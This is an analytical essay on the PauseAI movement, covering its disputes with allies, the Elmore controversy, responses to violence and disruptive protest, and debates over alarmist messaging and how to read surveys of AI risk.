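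The order of events does not prove that the letter caused the change, because DeepMind already had a relationship with the institute and may have planned to give it access anyway. But the sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that protest makes companies refuse to cooperate. It also shows that pressure is most likely to work for requests like the one in the letter, which asked the company to keep a promise it had already made, at little cost to its business. A pause would cost the company a great deal.

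Insults have not hardened Anthropic's position either. In the first half of 2026 it said publicly that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. Protesters can't claim much credit for this, given the worries of Anthropic's own founders.

Elmore told Shapira that she had expected to spend much of her time protesting against the industry, but that PauseAI US now concentrates on getting voters to talk to their representatives. She has moved from San Francisco to Washington. The new strategy depends less on good relations with Anthropic than on good relations with other people who lobby Congress.

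### Relations with other safety advocates

Under da Rui and Fournes's post, a commenter from the French safety centre CeSIA suggested that PauseAI's main problem is its low reputation. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence asked for something similar and attracted far more support. Fournes replied that the commenter was confusing reputation with reach, since the institute spent $17 million in 2024. But he acknowledged that people like the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio keep their distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle ground.

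Fournes presents this as a division of labour, and it may be one. Da Rui and Fournes borrow the activist Bill Moyer's idea that a movement needs four roles: ordinary citizens who accept the cause, organisers, reformers inside institutions, and rebels. They cast PauseAI as the organiser. A scientist who advises governments has good reason not to appear at PauseAI's rallies, even if he agrees with much of what the speakers say, and more money would not change that.

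The most serious quarrel with allies concerns PauseAI US. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, argued under the same post that nobody could assess PauseAI Global without considering Elmore's conduct. He said Elmore had repeatedly attacked him for attending a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and had likened him to a supporter of slavery. He also cited her attacks on Amanda Askell of Anthropic, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had publicly opposed, and on staff at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies Congress. Kasten quoted a post in which Elmore wrote that her tweets represent the worldview of PauseAI US. He said PauseAI Global and PauseAI US had both refused when he asked them to stand up against the attacks.

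Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, defended the approach. He wrote that people who join AI companies mostly receive praise on social media, so it is valuable for somebody to confront them with the view that advancing AI is personally and morally wrong. A PauseAI US employee told Kasten that the organisation's top priority was arranging meetings between volunteers and congressional offices, not Elmore's tweets. The employee also extended the moral criticism to the companies' sales and design staff. Kasten asked whether this meant defending the personal attacks themselves, and another commenter called the employee's answer a deflection.

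Elmore is unapologetic about criticising people by name. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, she called him a sellout, and she told Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She thinks some people at the companies want to bring about superintelligence whether or not the rest of the world agrees, which she describes as a coup, so she doesn't see the dispute as a small one between allies. Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, supports her aims but objected to her habit of psychoanalysing the people she criticises.

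Someone can believe that working at Anthropic is wrong and still think these attacks are a mistake. If Elmore's aim is to discourage people from joining AI companies, neither she nor Cuba has shown that the attacks do so. The effect on donors is mixed. Kasten will not give his own money, though he still recommends PauseAI US to people whose values fit it, while another commenter liked many of Elmore's posts and became more interested in donating after reading them. The attacks on other lobbyists are harder to justify, because they damage relations with people who do the same work in the same building, and they can't stop anyone from training a model.

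PauseAI Global cannot easily stay out of this. A commenter observed that whatever either organisation does will reflect on the other as long as they share a name. Journalists mix them up. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, for example, describes Elmore as the founder of PauseAI's "US branch". PauseAI adds to the confusion by listing PauseAI US on its website among the national organisations in a network it coordinates.

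A PauseAI staff member promised that Fournes would reply to Kasten after returning from leave. About six weeks later Kasten wrote that he had heard nothing, and Fournes's comments contained no answer as of September 2026. The closest thing to an answer came earlier, in PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* (2026), which says that PauseAI does not advocate personal attacks because it believes they are unethical, but names nobody. Kasten's complaint stands until PauseAI applies that principle to Elmore, which would take only a sentence, or explains why it does not apply.

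In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that supporters of any mass movement for AI safety commit themselves to specific demands, so a later change of goal feels like betrayal and leads to splits. The quarrel over Elmore shows that a movement can also splinter without changing its goal, since she and Kasten disagree over how to treat people.

### Violence, disruption and the radical flank

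In April 2026 someone attacked Sam Altman's home. According to Fortune (2026), the suspect also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. He had been active on PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI and a separate group, Stop AI, condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

PauseAI called the attacks morally wrong and harmful to its aims, and said that it offers people who feel desperate a democratic way to act. Under its protest code, participants promise to remain nonviolent, obey the law, cooperate with the police and report anyone who breaks the rules. Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI will publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence, and that a lasting association with violence could be catastrophic for the movement.

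It is unclear whether a movement like PauseAI makes such attacks more or less likely. Telling large numbers of people that a few companies may kill everyone could push an unstable person towards violence. Transformer suggests the attack may instead have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn fear and anger into politics. That would be an argument for PauseAI. A single attack by someone who had found PauseAI's server and was not satisfied with it fits both explanations.

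Other campaigners have chosen disruption. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public. A few days later, Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. He wants Anthropic to stop developing AI and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to Davis (2026) in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*. Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that 2 December was his tenth day without food. Elmore says she expelled the founders of one disruptive group from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. She doesn't name the group, but she complains that it more or less stole PauseAI's name, which suggests she means Stop AI.

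More radical groups might help PauseAI. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this idea, known as the radical flank effect, in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical group in the same movement, because the moderate group looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not.

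That last result undercuts an argument PauseAI's supporters like to make. *Explaining the Joke* repeats Elmore's version, that fringe groups give moderate advocates more room to work. If the experiments are a guide, PauseAI's stronger demands do little to help more cautious safety groups, because PauseAI makes them politely. Stop AI could do more for PauseAI, but only if the public can tell the two apart. The participants in the experiments read clear descriptions of separate groups, whereas people who follow the news have to distinguish PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI, and remember that a suspect who posted on PauseAI's server did not belong to the group.

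## The movement's texts and opinion surveys: is the message alarmist?

PauseAI's marches are orderly, but some marchers chant that they don't want to die. Critics call the message alarmist, and they mean several different things by that.

Marcus Abramovitch called PauseAI's premise "doomy" in Eevee's thread. He thought it made sense only for someone who puts the risk of extinction extremely high and believes that only an indefinite pause could prevent it. Matrice Jacobine worried that the campaigners would lose credibility if no catastrophe came, and that people might not listen if dangerous AI arrived later than they had predicted.

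Abramovitch is wrong about the probability. Someone with a p(doom) of 5% can support a pause, because cutting the risk by even half a percentage point could be worth a five-year delay. His point about certainty is stronger. One of PauseAI's Core Positions is that alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems consistent with human values, "will very likely not be solved within the next decade". Someone who thought researchers had an even chance of solving it in five years might share PauseAI's fears and still prefer a shorter pause.

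### A manufactured panic?

Conservative writers went further in September 2026. Eastman (2026) wrote about a small march outside OpenAI and Anthropic under the title *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. Dragu (2026) asked in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* whether the warnings were an excuse for global control. Other critics suspect a commercial motive. Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. Bode (2026) argued in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the press's obsession with doomsday distracts from a deadlier problem, regulators' failure to protect the public.

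In its FAQ, PauseAI uses a timeline to dispute the claim that warnings about extinction are marketing for AI companies. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others have given such warnings since the early 2000s, and they had no AI to sell. Sam Altman wrote about extinction on his blog in 2015, but when the post came up at a Senate hearing in May 2023, he talked about jobs. OpenAI first mentioned the risk later that month, after Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about it and PauseAI had announced its first protest. PauseAI adds that companies usually play down the dangers of their products.

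These dates are good evidence that the industry did not invent the idea. They don't rule out companies profiting from it, because an investor and a regulator can draw opposite conclusions from the same warning. The FAQ's account also ends in 2023.

Some evidence suggests that talk of extinction is not a distraction. The forum essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 American and British participants, in which stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. However, Bode's complaint is mainly about a separate issue, what journalists choose to cover.

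Dragu's question is fair in one respect, because PauseAI does want an international agency that could refuse large training runs anywhere. But an organisation can want that control because it fears extinction, without having invented the fear to get it. PauseAI also has so little money that a global conspiracy is unlikely to be working through it.

### What PauseAI tells its speakers

An early version of PauseAI's theory of change told campaigners to defer to experts, use simple language and show emotion. The longer *Communication Strategy*, a copy of which is hosted on another website, repeats these rules and adds more. Speakers should stress uncertainty, and should never say that AI will take over or that general AI will arrive in a given number of years. They must not spread rumours. They also should not hide how worried they are to protect their credibility, because if every organisation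 did that, nobody would be left to tell the truth. In its statement of values, PauseAI also refuses to sugarcoat the message, but asks members to be "extra careful to not look crazy".

Most of this is good advice for honest campaigners, and letting frightened people show their fear isn't alarmist. But the strategy also calls for speakers to describe AI models as "digital brains" and the race as "humanity vs AI", which does little to stress uncertainty.

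In its 2026 playbook for spokespeople, PauseAI recommends a calmer opening and tells speakers, "Don't lead with science fiction." It advises them to start with AI that people already know, such as programs that write emails or replace customer service staff, and then explain that companies are building far more powerful systems.

But the playbook breaks the older rule about dates. It warns that "we may have less than a decade", and it tells speakers that surveys of AI researchers consistently show a majority expecting transformative AI within ten years. In 2024, Jacobine read the surveys as putting general AI in the middle of this century on one definition and in the next century on another. Forecasts have probably shortened since then, but "consistently" would still be wrong. In its Core Positions, PauseAI makes the safer claim that "many leading experts" take the possibility seriously.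 If its speakers said the same, opponents would have less to quote against them in 2036 if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

### What the surveys of researchers mean

PauseAI's press release for the London march of February 2026 quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that if companies build a superintelligence, most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 percent. In the same release, Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK said there was a scientific consensus that such systems could be catastrophic, and added that "this is not hyperbole".

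Russell's range is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's own FAQ, which gives AI researchers in general a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%. A median of 5% means that at least half of these researchers said 5% or less, so most of them can't have said 10% or more. Russell may have meant only safety researchers, whose average the FAQ puts at 30%, and the surveys may not have asked about his exact scenario, but a newspaper reader would not know that.

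The mean is higher than the median because large answers pull it up. If half the researchers said 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 23% for the mean to reach 14%. 14% is therefore not the typical researcher's estimate. For safety researchers, the FAQ gives only an average and a range, so readers can't tell whether a few extreme answers raise that average too.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI after the event was 70%. People who attend such an event are not a typical sample, and PauseAI is right to warn about selection bias in its own figures, which are also probably several years old.

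PauseAI illustrates the 14% with an aeroplane. Would you board one if its engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing? Hardly anyone would board at 5% either, so the choice between mean and median makes little difference here. The other assumptions matter more:

- Aircraft engineers know how their parts perform and how often planes crash, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence.
- A passenger who stays at the airport loses a trip, but a world that does without advanced AI may lose cures for diseases.
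- The researchers were judging the whole future of AI and not a single flight. PauseAI itself says in the FAQ that most of the next models will probably not threaten humanity's existence.

The comparison is too favorable to the industry in one way, because passengers choose to fly, while a superintelligence could kill people who never wanted anyone to build it.

### Is a 1% risk enough?

Greg Colbourn, arguing with Jacobine in Eevee's thread, tried to show that even a sceptic should want a pause. Suppose that general AI has a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and that if it arrives it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Multiplying the two gives 1%. Colbourn said that people would never tolerate such a risk from the drug, nuclear or aviation industries, and that it was more than enough reason to shut everything down immediately. (His own estimates were 50% and 90%, which give 45%.)

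Jacobine replied that industry regulations tend to rest on statistical averages rather than personal guesses multiplied together, and compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger gets your wallet by promising an enormous reward that is almost certainly imaginary. Jacobine added that climate change, biodiversity loss and pandemics might each carry a 1% risk of global catastrophe, yet few environmentalists want to halt all industry at once. Colbourn answered that a 1% risk is far too high to count as Pascal's mugging. He also said that countries can prevent a climate catastrophe without stopping all industry, but he thought a single unaligned superintelligence would be enough to cause doom.

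They then turned to Metaculus, a forecasting website. Jacobine multiplied a less than 25% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the end of the decade by a less than 8% chance that it would run out of control in the classic way, which gives less than 2%. Colbourn wanted to count a permanent "AI dystopia" as doom too, which raised the second figure to 27% and the result to almost 7%. Changing the definition more than tripled the estimated risk, which is a good reason to be wary of such calculations.

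Still, Colbourn is right that a 1% risk, or about 80 million expected deaths, is too much to ignore. Nuclear engineers also multiply estimated probabilities, although they can test many of the parts. But a 1% risk doesn't by itself justify an immediate halt, because the decision also depends on how much of the risk a pause would remove and what its downsides would be.

Jacobine's best point was that PauseAI's protesters don't talk about a 1% chance that everyone dies. Someone who joined because a speaker said we were all likely to die might feel misled to hear that the argument works just as well at 1%. Colbourn said he would happily accept damage to his reputation if everyone survived, and that the campaign might be the only reason they did. This doesn't answer Jacobine's worry that a discredited movement would make a later catastrophe more likely.

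### The march that was too doomy and not doomy enough

Other critics complain that PauseAI says too little about extinction. Much of their evidence comes from the London march, which PauseAI UK organised with Pull the Plug, a new British group that campaigns mostly against AI's present harms.

The turnout is disputed. PauseAI counted more than 300 marchers, and Transformer put the peak at about 300. Transformer also reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500, which is compatible with the lower counts because it covers the whole day, including an assembly after the march. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) claimed "thousands", which looks like a large exaggeration.

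A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post said that a PauseAI representative had given a speech without mentioning existential risk. The commenter had noticed the same omission in campaigns aimed at British MPs and was hesitating to donate because of it. Transformer, however, reported that PauseAI's leaders did speak of existential risk. Both accounts can be true, because PauseAI had more than one speaker. Irina Tavera, its organising director, emphasised the dangers of autonomous weapons in an early speech.

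*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), by someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, describes a "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood with a few references to extinction. The writer liked Fournes's speech but thought sillier ones overshadowed it. One speaker complained about nuclear power, and part of the crowd chanted "Stop the slop!" Yet *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* objects that the same march had too much "doomer" rhetoric.

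Da Rui and Fournes say that people who came to the assembly because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". The participant who complained about the speech flatly denied this. People had talked at tables of about eight, and each table then reported a list of concerns. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* supports the denial. At the writer's table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three about other things. Another table agreed only that users should be able to hide the AI button in apps like WhatsApp. The organisers had also chosen the demand for a pause before the march. PauseAI has its own rule against unverified information, so its leaders should withdraw the claim.

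### Starting with jobs

PauseAI has deliberately shifted its message towards nearer-term harms. Its 2026 campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses fear of unemployment to start a conversation about catastrophe. The French chapter held three demonstrations, collected more than seventy testimonies and recruited six partner organisations. The words "not just" give fair warning of the wider subject, even if the campaign could look like a bait and switch.

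The best evidence for the approach is a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. For *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the researchers measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) likewise found that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation and that nearer harms raised more concern.

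The essay goes too far when it treats PauseAI's turnout as further proof. It compares 300 marchers in London with 1,800 signatures on a Pennsylvania petition against a data centre, but signing a petition is much easier than marching. The extinction warnings of September 2026 also brought the British campaign many new supporters. Opening with extinction may work poorly in an ordinary month but well when AI researchers are giving the same warning on the news.

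### Drift towards opposing AI in general

A campaign that recruits people through other grievances may end up addressing those grievances instead of its own. Jacobine feared that PauseAI's allies, from environmentalists to copyright lobbyists, would pull it towards policies on image generators, which have little to do with extinction, or towards rules that strengthen the biggest companies. Colbourn said that a pause would help every cause opposed to AI. Jacobine disagreed, arguing that stopping only the largest models would do almost nothing for an illustrator whose work today's systems already imitate.

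PauseAI's values include "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires", meaning that people can fear different things as long as they all want a pause. But the London crowd wanted different things. Pull the Plug calls for binding citizens' assemblies, and a musician told Transformer he would license legitimate uses of AI.

A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in human extinction than in other complaints about AI. The chapter tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

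Da Rui and Fournes rely on the charter, the code of conduct and the revocable licence to prevent drift. For the same purpose, chapters use approved training material and pass important press requests to the communications director. The global team is also taking control of the domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, but had not finished by mid-2026.

These are sensible controls over chapters, but PauseAI can't control its partners in the same way. Its leaders promise "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment", while its *Growth strategy* advises members not to push other groups away for disagreeing with some of PauseAI's ideas. Doing both can be awkward. In October 2026, eight months after marching with PauseAI, Pull the Plug published Jones (2026), *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, which attacks PauseAI's main message by dismissing AI researchers' warnings of extinction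 as "criti-hype", or self-criticism that serves as publicity.

### A popular cause and a small movement

The *Communication Strategy* tells campaigners that most people already support a pause. Surveys do show widespread unease about AI. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, cited in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. King's College London found that the share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026.

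Neither result shows that people want an indefinite halt under an international treaty, or that they fear extinction. A commenter in Eevee's thread pointed out that people can want to slow AI down for reasons other than existential risk. In the King's survey, the most common reason for limiting one's own use of AI was privacy and security. American message tests had similar results. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents backed six policies, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe, but a pause was not among the six. PauseAI can count many of these people as potential supporters, but not as current ones.

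Answering a survey also takes much less effort than writing to a politician. An Australian volunteer recalled that, at a first meeting with an MP's office, a staffer said no constituent had ever raised AI, though surveys showed that four fifths of the public were concerned about it.

The CeSIA commenter who blamed PauseAI's low reputation pointed out that ControlAI attracts far more support for a similar concern, and wondered whether an organisation does better when it leaves its ultimate demand out of its name. Fournes replied that ControlAI's budget is about ten times PauseAI's, and that subscribing to a newsletter takes less commitment than organising one's neighbours.

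ControlAI's experience supports Fournes's point about reach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million. ControlAI had the same reputation in both cases but paid for the larger audience. Da Rui and Fournes also say that about two hundred people apply to volunteer every month, faster than the federation can absorb them.

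But reputation matters more for people who already know PauseAI well. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* shares PauseAI's fear and its demand, yet its writer would probably not attend another march that PauseAI organised with a group the writer disliked. A larger advertising budget would not change that. PauseAI has dealt more directly with another source of embarrassment by formally distancing itself from Elmore's organisation, as the title of the forum post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* records. This may reassure donors who disliked her attacks on individuals, if they can tell the two organisations apart.
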